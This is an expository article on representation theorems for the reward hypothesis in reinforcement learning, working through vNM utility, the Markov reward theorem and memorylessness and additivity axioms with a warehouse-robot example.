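# Representation theorems for the reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning

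## The reward hypothesis and the utility theory used to test it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. A designer can teach a robot to walk by rewarding forward motion, or teach a program to win at chess by giving it +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The reward hypothesis is the claim that for every goal there is some reward such that pursuing the goal is equivalent to maximizing the reward. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, wrote in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...", where a scalar is a single number.

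The sentence also appears in the textbook that Sutton wrote with Andrew Barto, and a set of lecture slides, *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), credits both Sutton and a 2017 lecture on it by Michael Littman. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) pairs the hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If Sutton and McCarthy are both right, solving reinforcement learning would also solve artificial intelligence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among three implicit assumptions of the field that should be reconsidered. The "reward is enough" thesis of Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) is a different claim. It explains intelligence and its abilities as means of maximizing reward, while the reward hypothesis concerns only what a goal is.

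Sutton's hypothesis is too imprecise to prove or refute as stated. It doesn't specify what counts as a goal, what kind of sum the reward goes into, or what it takes for a goal to be "well thought of" as maximizing that sum. The answer also depends on what information the reward can use. Suppose a manager wants a warehouse robot to deliver a parcel every day, but never by the same route two days running. A reward can express this goal if it may depend on yesterday's route. If it may depend only on the robot's latest step, it is hard to see how it could.

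### A robot with a parcel

The warehouse robot moves on a floor of six squares, arranged in two rows of three. It starts at the bottom left with a parcel, and the drop-off point is at the bottom right. The square between them is wet. The robot is the agent, and everything it interacts with, including the floor and the parcel, is the environment. At each step the robot receives an observation, which here is either the square it stands on or the fact that its parcel is broken. It then picks an action: move up, down, left or right, release the parcel, or stop.

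An observation together with the action taken on it is a transition, and a finite sequence of transitions is a history. Crossing the wet square produces this one:

(start, right), (wet square, right), (drop-off, release)

Going round by the top row takes longer:

(start, up), (top left, right), (top middle, right), (top right, down), (drop-off, release)

The robot slips on the wet square one time in four and breaks the parcel. When this happens, the last transition of the short route is (broken parcel, stop) instead.

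A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "cross the wet square" or "go round". To compare policies by reward, suppose each move has a reward of −1, releasing the parcel at the drop-off has a reward of 10, and stopping has a reward of 0. The return of a history is the sum of its rewards. The return is 8 for a quick delivery, 6 for a delivery by the top row, −2 for a broken parcel, and 0 if the robot stops at once. The value of a policy is its expected return from a given state. From the start, going round has a value of 6 and crossing has a value of ¾ × 8 + ¼ × (−2) = 5.5, so going round is better.

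Many reinforcement learning problems also have a discount, a multiplier between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the second reward is multiplied by 0.9, the third by 0.81, and so on. Going round is now worth about 3.12 and crossing about 4.18, because the long route delays the reward of 10. The ranking has reversed even though no reward has changed, so choosing the discount is part of choosing the goal.

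"Markov" means that something does not depend on the past beyond the present state or step. This environment is Markov because the robot's current square and action determine the probabilities of its next observation. The reward is Markov because it depends only on the latest transition. If the manager gave the reward of 10 only to a robot that had kept off the wet square, the reward for releasing the parcel would not be Markov, because it would depend on earlier steps. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that practitioners have a strong reason to like Markov rewards, since they suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that compute the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it.

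### Pinning the sentence down

Bowling and colleagues replace each phrase of the hypothesis with an explicit assumption. They take "goals and purposes" to be a preference relation over lotteries, where a lottery is a probability distribution over finite histories. This relation does not depend on the environment, so a manager can prefer one history to another even if the floor plan makes both impossible. It also determines preferences over policies. One policy is at least as good as another if, for every history length from some point onward, the manager likes the lottery over histories it produces at least as well as the one the other policy produces.

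"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" defines the "cumulative sum" using a reward for each transition and a discount that may differ between transitions, which covers plain totals, constant discounting and tasks that end. The paper treats two meanings of "received", one in which the agent works out the reward from its own observations and one in which an outside observer supplies it. A goal is "well thought of" in terms of reward when some reward and discount rank all policies exactly as the goal does.

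This last reading requires only that two rankings agree, so a reward counts even if no engineer would think to write it down. The first assumption is more contestable. *On Tasks and Rewards* separates what a task is from which signal can express it, and its definition of a task includes sets of acceptable policies and orderings of policies. Under that definition, a Markov reward cannot express every task, even in small finite environments. Bowling and colleagues start from histories and list conditions under which a Markov reward does exist. The two results are consistent because they concern different things that a person might mean by a goal.

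### Four axioms on preferences

A ranking of histories is not enough to guide the robot. Suppose the manager ranks a quick delivery first, then a delivery by the top row, then the robot never setting out, and a broken parcel last. This ranking doesn't determine whether the robot should risk the wet square, because it doesn't show how much better one history is than the next. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives this as the reason for moving from preferences over outcomes to preferences over lotteries.

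Daniel Bernoulli had proposed in 1738 that people facing a gamble maximize an expected utility, a number attached to each outcome. He was trying to explain why nobody would pay a huge sum to play a certain coin game whose expected winnings are infinite. His proposal remained a hypothesis for two centuries, until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that it follows from four conditions on preferences. These are the vNM axioms. Write A ≽ B when A is at least as good as B, A ≻ B when it is strictly better, and A ∼ B when the two are equally good. Let pA + (1−p)C be the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. For all lotteries A, B and C:

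- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p from 0 to 1, pA + (1−p)C ∼ B.

Completeness leaves room for indifference but none for a manager who cannot compare two lotteries at all. Transitivity rules out going round in circles.

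To illustrate independence, suppose a power cut may keep the robot at its starting square whatever the manager decides. The decision matters only if the power stays on, and then the manager faces the same choice as before. So a manager who prefers going round to crossing should still prefer it when there is a chance of a power cut. Continuity means that there is always a break-even point. However much the manager hates broken parcels, some small enough chance of one is worth accepting for a quicker delivery. This seems less harmless when lives are at risk instead of parcels. Each of the four axioms has critics, whose arguments are covered later.

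### The theorem, with numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, a number for each history, such that

A ≽ B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B),

where the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of the histories in it. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation: anyone may multiply all the utilities by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, and no other change is possible.

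Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh build a utility for four abstract outcomes by finding points of indifference, and the same procedure works for the manager's preferences. The best history, the quick delivery, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, the broken parcel, gets 0. The manager then compares a guaranteed delivery by the top row with a gamble between these two extremes, and we vary the odds until the manager is indifferent. If this happens when the gamble has an 80% chance of the quick delivery, the top-row delivery has a utility of 0.8. If the break-even chance for the robot that never sets out is 20%, that history has a utility of 0.2.

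With these numbers, the robot can choose between the routes, which it could not do from the ranking alone. Crossing the wet square yields a quick delivery three times in four and a broken parcel otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.75. Going round has an expected utility of 0.8, so the robot should go round. If someone mops the floor and the chance of a slip falls to one in ten, the expected utility of crossing rises to 0.9, and the robot should cross.

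The proof follows the same procedure. Among finitely many histories, let b be the best and w the worst, and suppose b ≻ w. If all the histories are equally good, any constant works as the utility.

1. Of two gambles between b and w, the one with the greater chance of b is better. Let the chances be p and q, with p > q. Both gambles then share a chance q of b and a chance 1−p of w. They differ only in the remaining p−q, where one yields b and the other w, and independence lets us ignore what they share.
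2. By continuity, each history x is exactly as good as some gamble between b and w. Call the chance of b in that gamble u(x). By step 1 there is only one such number.
3. Take any lottery that yields history xᵢ with probability pᵢ. Independence allows us to replace each xᵢ with its equivalent gamble. What remains is a single gamble between b and w, in which the chance of b is Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), the expected utility of the lottery.
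4. By step 1 again, the better of two lotteries is the one for which this sum is greater.

The construction relies on completeness and transitivity throughout. Without them, there might be no best history, and the first and last items in a chain of indifferences might not be equally good. Even with them, the set of all finite histories is infinite and may have no best or worst member. In that case, we can take any two histories that are not equally good, call the better one b and the worse one w, and extend the scale beyond them. If x is better than b, then by continuity there is a p at which b ∼ px + (1−p)w, and we assign x the utility 1/p.

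Conversely, any ranking of lotteries by the expectation of some u satisfies the axioms. It is complete and transitive because the ordering of real numbers is. It satisfies independence because mixing two lotteries with the same C, at the same odds, multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by a positive p, which does not change its sign. It satisfies continuity because B is exactly as good as a mixture that gives A with probability p = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)) and C otherwise. When A and C are equally good, any p works.

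The utility function u is unique up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. If v is another utility function for the same preferences, then v(x) = u(x)v(b) + (1 − u(x))v(w), because x is as good as its gamble between b and w. This rearranges to v(x) = v(w) + (v(b) − v(w))u(x), where v(b) − v(w) is positive. For example, multiplying the manager's four utilities by 10 and subtracting 2 gives 8, 6, 0 and −2. These are the undiscounted returns of the four histories under the reward function above, so that reward function represents the manager's preferences over these histories.

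### What a representation theorem delivers

A representation theorem is a proof that preferences meet certain axioms if and only if a numerical function of a certain form ranks outcomes as they do. If the preferences meet the axioms, such a function exists, which is what a believer in the reward hypothesis needs. A sceptic can use the converse by finding a single goal that breaks an axiom, since no function of that form exists for that goal. The uniqueness clause specifies which features of the function the preferences fix and which can be chosen freely.

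The theorem applies to any manager whose choices fit the axioms, whether they use a spreadsheet or decide on instinct, so it does not imply that anyone computes the number or feels it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe a utility function as an "encoding" of a preference relation. Abel and Ho borrow a distinction from linguistics to argue that rewards and utilities belong to the syntax of goals, the form in which someone writes them down, while their meaning lies in the preferences they stand for. In their example, a value of "4.3" means nothing on its own. Two functions with quite different numbers mean the same thing if they stand for the same preferences.

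Comparisons between differences in utility carry information, even though single utility numbers do not. On the 0-to-1 scale, the manager gains 0.2 from a quick delivery instead of a top-row one, and 0.6 from a top-row delivery instead of none. On the other scale, the gains are 2 and 6. The ratio is one to three on both scales, and on every other scale the theorem permits, because it reflects which gambles the manager would accept.

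### One number per history, one number per step

So far each history has been a single indivisible outcome, like a prize in a raffle. This is enough for the vNM theorem but not for reinforcement learning. The robot's world has seven possible observations and six actions, hence 42 transitions, so a Markov reward function is a table with 42 entries. But there are 42¹⁰ sequences of just ten transitions, about 17 quadrillion, and the theorem assigns a separate utility to each. The four axioms do not relate the utility of one history to that of another, even when the two share most of their steps. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that an agent whose preferences satisfy only these axioms might have to consult its whole past before each choice, even in a Markov environment.

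There is a cheap way to turn utilities into rewards. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a transition t, after a history h, as the change in utility that t brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h·t is h followed by t. Add these rewards up along a history and the intermediate terms cancel. The sum is the utility of the whole history less the utility of the empty one, which is the same constant for every policy, so maximizing expected reward is maximizing expected utility. If a reward may depend on the entire history, then, the four axioms are enough to make the hypothesis true.

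The reward in the formula depends on the history h, and a Markov reward cannot always replace it. Suppose a second manager minds wet tracks at the drop-off. On a scale where the empty history has utility 0, reaching the drop-off by the top row has utility −4, and releasing the parcel there raises it to 6. Reaching the drop-off across the wet square has utility −2, and releasing the parcel raises it only to 2. The same transition, (drop-off, release), adds 10 in the first case and 4 in the second. A Markov reward assigns it a single value, so a plain sum of Markov rewards cannot match this manager's utilities. The history-dependent reward can, but computing it generally requires a complete memory of the past, which Bowling and colleagues point out may be beyond any bounded agent or observer. A discount that varies by transition might account for the difference in a case like this. Bowling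 and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to establish exactly when a Markov reward and such a discount suffice. The axiom constrains how preferences between two futures may change when the same transition comes before both.

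## The temporal indifference axiom and the Markov reward theorem

The fifth axiom concerns what happens when a transition comes before a history. Bowling and colleagues assume finitely many observations and actions. They write t·h for the history that begins with transition t and continues with h, and ε for the empty history. If A is a lottery over histories, t·A is the lottery that puts t in front of whichever history A yields. The manager has preferences over all lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes.

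These preferences do not depend on the floor plan, so a reward function that represents them will still represent them if the manager moves the robot to another warehouse. Only the behaviour that achieves the goal changes, and the robot has to work out the new behaviour. Bowling and colleagues see this as an advantage, because if a goal were simply a policy, an agent would only have to carry it out.

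The floor plan enters when the manager compares policies. An environment e gives the probability of each next observation after any history. A policy π gives the probability of each action, given the history and the latest observation. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole history:

e(o₁) π(a₁ | o₁) × e(o₂ | o₁, a₁) π(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) × …

The probabilities of all n-step histories under a policy π form a lottery, D(π, n). For the policy of crossing the wet square, D(π, 3) is a three-in-four chance of a quick delivery and a one-in-four chance of a broken parcel. The manager likes policy π₁ at least as much as π₂ if D(π₁, n) ≽ D(π₂, n) for every n from some N onward.

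A reward ranks policies too. Let r(t) be the reward for transition t and γ(t) its discount, a number from 0 to 1. The expected return of a policy over n steps is

V(π, n) = E[r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + … + γ(t₁)⋯γ(tₙ₋₁)r(tₙ)]

and π₁ is at least as good as π₂ if V(π₁, n) ≥ V(π₂, n) for every n from some N onward. The hypothesis requires some r and γ for which the two rankings agree.

Bowling and colleagues follow White (2017) in giving each transition its own discount. A transition with a discount of 0 ends the task, because it multiplies all later rewards by zero. The robot's "stop" action could work this way.

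### Why a history-dependent reward proves little

The previous section used the four vNM axioms to define a history-dependent reward, r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h). Suppose a manager wants the robot to pick up a key and then open a door. Doing nothing, picking up only the key, and opening only the door each have a utility of 0, but picking up the key and then opening the door has a utility of 1. The formula gives a reward of 0 for opening the door first and 1 for opening it after picking up the key.

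Bowling and colleagues say that rewards of this kind make the hypothesis trivially true. The formula only restates the utilities as differences, so the manager must know the utility of every history before writing down any reward. Such rewards are also of little use to a learner, because the reward for a transition after one history does not generally predict its reward after another, and a growing history never repeats. A Markov reward avoids these problems, but it requires the manager's preferences to have more structure.

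### From "how much better" to an axiom

Someone can use preferences over lotteries to express how much better one outcome is than another, without mentioning utility. In the earlier example, the manager gains three times as much in going from no delivery to a top-row delivery as in going from a top-row delivery to a quick one. The manager can express this by being indifferent between a certain top-row delivery and a gamble with a 75% chance of a quick delivery and a 25% chance that the robot never sets out.

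Bowling and colleagues derive their axiom by generalizing this translation. Suppose we want to state that A beats B by α times as much as C beats D, where α is positive.

1. In utilities, this is u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D)).
2. Moving the negative terms across gives u(A) + αu(D) = u(B) + αu(C).
3. Dividing by 1 + α makes the weights on each side add up to 1: 1/(1+α) u(A) + α/(1+α) u(D) = 1/(1+α) u(B) + α/(1+α) u(C).
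4. Each side is now the expected utility of a mixture of two lotteries. Equal expected utilities mean indifference, so 1/(1+α) A + α/(1+α) D ∼ 1/(1+α) B + α/(1+α) C.

The last line contains no utilities. In the delivery case, α is 3 and both A and D are the top-row delivery, so the mixture on the left gives the top-row delivery with certainty.

Now let A and B be two possible continuations, and suppose that putting t first makes the gap between them γ(t) times as large. In other words, t·A beats t·B by γ(t) times as much as A beats B. Substituting these into step 4, and writing w for the weight 1/(1+γ(t)), gives

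w(t·A) + (1−w)B ∼ w(t·B) + (1−w)A

The temporal γ-indifference axiom requires each transition t to have a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 for which the indifference holds for all lotteries A and B. The axiom is demanding because the same multiplier must fit every pair of continuations, though it is often easy to find one that fits a single pair.

When γ(t) = 1, the two mixtures are fair coin tosses. One yields A after a delay of t or B at once, and the other yields B after a delay of t or A at once. The manager must be indifferent between them, even if A is far better than B, and so must not care which future is delayed. When γ(t) = 0, the axiom reduces to t·A ∼ t·B, so the manager must be indifferent to what follows t.

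### The theorem and its proof

The Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues states that preferences satisfy the four vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a utility function u, a reward function r and a discount function γ with values from 0 to 1 such that u(ε) = 0, expected utility ranks lotteries as the manager does, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h. Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), which is the discounted sum in the definition of V. A condition on the first transition therefore determines how the rewards of the whole history add up.

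To prove that the axioms imply the equation, take a vNM utility function and add a constant so that u(ε) = 0. Define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Then apply the fifth axiom with A = h and B = ε, where t·ε is just t:

w(t·h) + (1−w)ε ∼ w(t·ε) + (1−w)h

The two sides have equal expected utility. Multiplying both by 1 + γ(t), which is 1/w, gives

u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h)

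Since u(ε) = 0 and u(t) = r(t), this is the equation we wanted.

For the converse, suppose the equation holds. Expected utility ranks the lotteries, so the vNM theorem guarantees the first four axioms. To get the fifth, rearrange the equation as u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) = r(t). The right-hand side does not depend on h, so for any two histories h₁ and h₂,

u(t·h₁) − γ(t)u(h₁) = u(t·h₂) − γ(t)u(h₂)

and therefore

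u(t·h₁) + γ(t)u(h₂) = u(t·h₂) + γ(t)u(h₁)

Dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns the two sides into the expected utilities of the two mixtures in the axiom. The published proof covers only single histories, but the axiom also applies to lotteries. Averaging the equation over the histories in a lottery A gives u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), and the same steps work for any two lotteries.

Setting u(ε) = 0 removes the freedom to add a constant to the utilities, so r is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. If the manager isn't indifferent between all histories, some history h has a nonzero utility, and γ(t) = (u(t·h) − u(t))/u(h). Rescaling u multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the manager's preferences over histories determine γ uniquely.

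The same kind of equation appears when the starting point is not a finished history. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) starts with preferences over prospects, which are courses of action from a given state, and derives

V(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a)V(T(s, a), Π)

Here aΠ means taking action a and then following the plan Π, and T(s, a) is what the environment does next. Instead of temporal γ-indifference, the paper uses an axiom of dynamic consistency, which requires today's preferences about tomorrow's actions to match tomorrow's preferences. It also notes that one could start from histories instead.

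### Preferences that fit and preferences that don't

Suppose transition a has a reward of 4 and a discount of 0.5, and transition b has a reward of 2 and a discount of 1. The history ab is worth 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, while ba is worth 2 + 1 × 4 = 6. The order matters even though both rewards are Markov, because a halves the value of whatever comes after it and b does not. We would get the same expected returns without a discount if each a had a 50% chance of ending the task.

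To check the axiom for t = a, take a and b as the two continuations. With γ(a) = 0.5, the weights in the mixtures are ⅔ and ⅓, so the manager should be indifferent between

⅔(aa) + ⅓(b) and ⅔(ab) + ⅓(a)

The history aa is worth 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. The first mixture is worth ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 2 = 4⅔ and the second is worth ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 4 = 4⅔, as the axiom requires. On its own, a is worth 2 more than b, but when another a comes first, the difference is 6 − 5 = 1. The difference between b and doing nothing also falls from 2 to 5 − 4 = 1.

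The manager with the key and the door violates the axiom. This manager is indifferent between opening the door and doing nothing, but prefers opening the door once the robot has picked up the key. Putting the key first therefore changes the difference in utility between the two from 0 to 1, and no multiplier can turn 0 into 1. If t is the key, A is the door and B is the empty history, the mixture on the left of the axiom has a utility of 1/(1+γ) and the mixture on the right has a utility of 0. These are unequal for every γ, including values above 1. The manager could fix this by letting the robot observe whether it has the key, because opening the door with the key and opening it without the key would then be different transitions.

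For the wet-tracks manager from the previous section, releasing the parcel after the wet square adds only 4 to utility instead of 10. A discount of 0.4 on the transition (wet square, right) accounts for the difference. Every move has a reward of −1, releasing the parcel has a reward of 10, and all other discounts on the two routes are 1. The top-row delivery is then worth −4 + 10 = 6 and the wet one −2 + 0.4 × 10 = 2, which are the manager's utilities.

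But the discount applies to everything that happens after the wet square, not only to the release. Suppose the robot reaches the drop-off and drives on without releasing the parcel, and the manager counts each extra move as a loss of one unit of battery power, whichever way the robot came. Crossing the wet square should then cut the value of a delivery to 40% but leave the loss from each move unchanged. No single discount does both, so this manager's preferences violate the axiom.

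### Recovering the reward from comparisons

If a manager's preferences satisfy all five axioms, an engineer can find r and γ by asking the manager to compare outcomes. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm for this.

1. List the empty history, every single transition t, and every transition followed by itself, t·t.
2. Sort the list from worst to best by asking about pairs.
3. For each outcome, vary the odds of a gamble between the best and the worst until the manager is indifferent, to within a chosen tolerance. The break-even chance of the best outcome is the utility.
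4. Subtract a constant from all the utilities so that the empty history has a utility of 0. The reward r(t) is then u(t).
5. Since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), set γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

In the example with a and b, the last step gives γ(a) = 6/4 − 1 = 0.5 and γ(b) = 4/2 − 1 = 1.

The number of questions depends on the number of transitions, not the number of histories. With m transitions, the sorting takes on the order of m log m comparisons, and for a fixed tolerance the number needed for the searches is proportional to m. The robot has 42 transitions, so the list contains 85 outcomes. Sorting them takes fewer than 500 questions. Each outcome between the best and the worst then needs ten more to find its break-even point to within a thousandth. The total is about 1,300 questions, which is tedious but possible, whereas it would be impossible to ask about each of the 17 quadrillion ten-step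 histories.

The published algorithm needs two repairs. One is to the search in step 3, which, as printed, changes the odds in the wrong direction, making the gamble worse when the manager already prefers the outcome to the gamble. Ordinary bisection, which halves the range of possible odds with each question, fixes this.

The formula in step 5 divides by u(t), so it fails when u(t) = 0, which happens when a transition on its own is exactly as good as doing nothing. The published paper does not address this case, and Bowling and colleagues use the same formula in a revised version online. Such transitions are common. If a chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, every move before the last has a reward of 0.

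The remedy is to ask about one more outcome. Choose a transition s whose utility is not 0, and find the utility of t·s. The theorem gives u(t·s) = r(t) + γ(t)u(s), so

γ(t) = (u(t·s) − r(t))/u(s)

A transition s with a non-zero reward always exists unless the manager is indifferent between all histories, because if every reward were 0, every utility would be 0 too. In the first version of their paper, from December 2022, Bowling and colleagues used this formula for all transitions, with the best transition as s, and gave a complexity on the order of m². Even the best transition can have a reward of 0, if all the others are worse than doing nothing, so picking any s with a non-zero reward is safer. Only transitions with a reward of 0 need the extra outcome, so the list grows by at most m and the complexity stays on the order of m log m.

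The algorithm does not check the axioms. In a world where the key and the door are the only transitions, its queries would cover the key, the door, the key twice and the door twice, but not the key followed by the door. If repeating either transition also has no value, all the queried outcomes are equally good, and the engineer would conclude that the manager has no goal.

### What the theorem implies about policies

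Bowling and colleagues go beyond the theorem they prove when they conclude that, given their assumptions about goals, policies and returns, the reward hypothesis holds for Markov rewards if and only if the five axioms do. The "if" part is correct because, when the axioms hold, the expected utility of D(π, n) is V(π, n), so the reward gives the manager's ranking of policies in every environment.

The "only if" part is true of preferences over lotteries, which the theorem covers, but not of preferences over policies. One reason is that the manager compares policies on histories of the same length. Suppose a and b are worth 4 and 2 with no discounting, but the manager subtracts 5 from the utility of any history with an odd number of steps. Then b alone has a utility of −3, which is worse than doing nothing. But a alone has a utility of −1 and ab has a utility of 6, so after a it is better to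 continue to b than to stop. The multiplier for a would have to be negative, which breaks the axiom. When two policies are compared after n steps, however, the deduction applies to both or to neither, so rewards of 4 and 2 rank all policies exactly as this manager does, in every environment. Nobody is likely to have such a preference, but it refutes the "only if" claim for policies.

A fixed environment allows more exceptions, because some histories never occur in it. Suppose the robot observes only the key until it picks it up, and only a door from then on. A history has a utility of 1 if the robot picks up the key and later opens the door, and 0 otherwise. These preferences break the axiom in the same way as before. But suppose opening the door has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0, and everything else has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. The robot cannot get to the door without the key,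 so the expected return of any policy over n steps is the probability that the robot has picked up the key and later opened the door by then. This Markov reward therefore ranks all the available policies correctly.

To refute the reward hypothesis for a particular warehouse, a critic must therefore show both that a goal breaks the axiom and that the robot can produce the histories on which it does so. The manager should check the reward again before moving the robot to another building. If the door there is already unlocked, the same reward would give the robot full reward for opening it without the key, which this manager considers worthless.

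## Memorylessness, additivity and path-obliviousness

Temporal γ-indifference is awkward to check because one number must fit every pair of continuations. A year earlier, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had published three conditions that involve no such number. Memorylessness, the weakest, yields a reward and a positive multiplier for each transition. Additivity yields a plain sum of rewards. Path-obliviousness, the strongest, makes the utility of a history depend only on where the history starts and ends.

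Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a slightly different setting from that of Bowling and colleagues. The agent moves between the states of a fixed Markov environment, and a transition consists of a state, an action and the next state. Each transition in a history must start in the state where the previous one ended. The environment determines which histories are possible, but the axioms don't use its transition probabilities. Each state has an empty history that starts and ends there, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat all of these as a single outcome with a utility of 0. The manager must therefore be indifferent between doing nothing in one state and doing nothing in another.

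### Two ways in and two ways out

The running example in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* has two routes from a starting state to a shared state, and two more from there to different ends. In a warehouse, the shared state could be a lift, which a robot reaches through the corridor or across the yard and then rides to the shop or the storeroom. The manager likes the corridor route to the lift at least as much as the yard route and, for a robot that starts at the lift, likes the shop at least as much as the storeroom.

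The vNM axioms alone permit any ranking of the four complete trips. For example, the manager might want the robot to visit the shop if it came through the corridor but the storeroom if it came across the yard, because the yard is muddy. The robot then has to remember how it got to the lift.

### Memorylessness

The memorylessness axiom applies to every history h that ends in a state s, and all lotteries A and B over histories that start from s:

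h·A ≽ h·B if and only if A ≽ B

The manager who worries about mud violates it, because crossing the yard first reverses the preference between the shop and the storeroom. The economist Tjalling Koopmans used a similar condition, stationarity, in 1960.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and memorylessness if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) for each transition such that u(ε) = 0 and

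u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

gives a utility function for those preferences. The proof relies on the uniqueness clause of the vNM theorem.

1. Take a vNM utility function u with u(ε) = 0, and fix a transition t.
2. Let v(A) = u(t·A) for every lottery A that can follow t. The value of v for a lottery is the average of its values for the histories in it, as with u.
3. By memorylessness, v ranks these lotteries exactly as u does, so u and v are two utility functions for the same preferences.
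4. Two such functions can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Call the factor m(t) and the constant r(t).

For the converse, applying the equation repeatedly gives u(h·A) = u(h) + m(h)u(A), where m(h) is the product of the multipliers along h. This product is positive, so putting h before each lottery preserves their ranking. The rewards are unique up to a positive factor. The multipliers are also unique, except where every possible continuation is as good as doing nothing, in which case any positive multiplier works.

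Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use the term "affine-reward Markov decision process" for a Markov environment with these two numbers for each transition. The ordinary Markov decision process, with a plain sum of rewards, is the special case in which every multiplier is 1.

### Why the rewards need not add up

Suppose the robot is carrying ice cream and the corridor is heated, so whatever the robot does after using the corridor counts for half as much. The corridor has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of ½, and the yard has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. The ride to the shop has a reward of 6 and the ride to the storeroom has a reward of 5. The four trips have these utilities:

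- corridor, then shop: 2 + ½ × 6 = 5
- corridor, then storeroom: 2 + ½ × 5 = 4.5
- yard, then shop: 1 + 6 = 7
- yard, then storeroom: 1 + 5 = 6

These preferences are memoryless, since the shop is better than the storeroom after either route. The corridor is also a better way to the lift than the yard. But going across the yard to the storeroom is better than going through the corridor to the shop. No plain sum of rewards can produce this ranking, because the corridor would need a larger reward than the yard, and the shop a larger reward than the storeroom, yet the rewards for the corridor and shop would need to have the smaller sum.

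Memorylessness is not enough for a plain sum, because it lets the manager ignore a past that two options share but not a shared future. The manager prefers the corridor to the yard if the robot stops at the lift, but prefers the yard if the robot goes on to the shop. The past can also change how strongly the manager prefers one future to another, but not which one the manager prefers. Here the manager prefers the shop to the storeroom by 1 after the yard and by ½ after the corridor.

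At the lift, the robot doesn't need to remember its route to choose what to do next. After a past h, it should maximize the expected value of u(h) + m(h)u(future). The past has already fixed u(h) and m(h), and m(h) is positive, so this is the same as maximizing the expected utility of the future. In a Markov environment, the probabilities of that future depend only on the present state. The multipliers do matter for earlier decisions. At the start, the corridor is worth 2 + ½ × 6 = 5 and the yard is worth 1 + 6 = 7, so the robot should cross the yard, although the corridor has the larger reward.

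Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, provided every policy has a well-defined value. This condition can fail when a task never ends, especially with multipliers above 1. The printed proof also has a gap. It takes an optimal policy for each starting state and builds the memoryless policy from their first actions. Suppose a robot can wait at the lift without penalty. "Wait once, then go to the shop" is then optimal, but a robot that repeats its first action whenever it is at the lift will wait forever. Going straight to the shop is also optimal and needs no memory, so the conclusion still holds in this example even though the construction fails. The proof works as written if there are finitely many states and actions and the task must end within a fixed number of steps.

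### Additivity

To get a plain sum, the axiom must fix how much better one future is than another, and not just which is better. Let h₁ and h₂ be two histories that end in the same state, let A and B be lotteries that start from that state, and let C and D be any lotteries at all. Additivity requires that, for every probability p,

p(h₁·A) + (1−p)C ≽ p(h₁·B) + (1−p)D

if and only if

p(h₂·A) + (1−p)C ≽ p(h₂·B) + (1−p)D

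In terms of utility, the first line means that p(u(h₁·A) − u(h₁·B)) is at least (1−p)(u(D) − u(C)). We can therefore use C and D to measure the utility gap between h₁·A and h₁·B. Since the manager can choose any C, D and p, the two lines always agree only if the gap is the same after h₂ as after h₁. Memorylessness is the special case in which C and D are the same lottery and h₂ is empty.

The theorem states that preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and additivity if and only if there is a reward function for which u(t·h) = r(t) + u(h), with u(ε) = 0. The reward is again unique up to a positive factor. Because additivity implies memorylessness, a reward and a multiplier already exist, and the proof only has to show that m(t) = 1. Take a history h that can follow t and has a nonzero utility. The manager is obviously indifferent between

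½h + ½ε and ½ε + ½h

since these are the same lottery. Additivity allows us to put t in front of the first half of each, which gives

½(t·h) + ½ε ∼ ½t + ½h

In terms of utility, r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) = 1. Conversely, if utility is an unweighted sum, replacing h₁ with h₂ changes both sides of a comparison by the same amount, so it cannot reverse the comparison.

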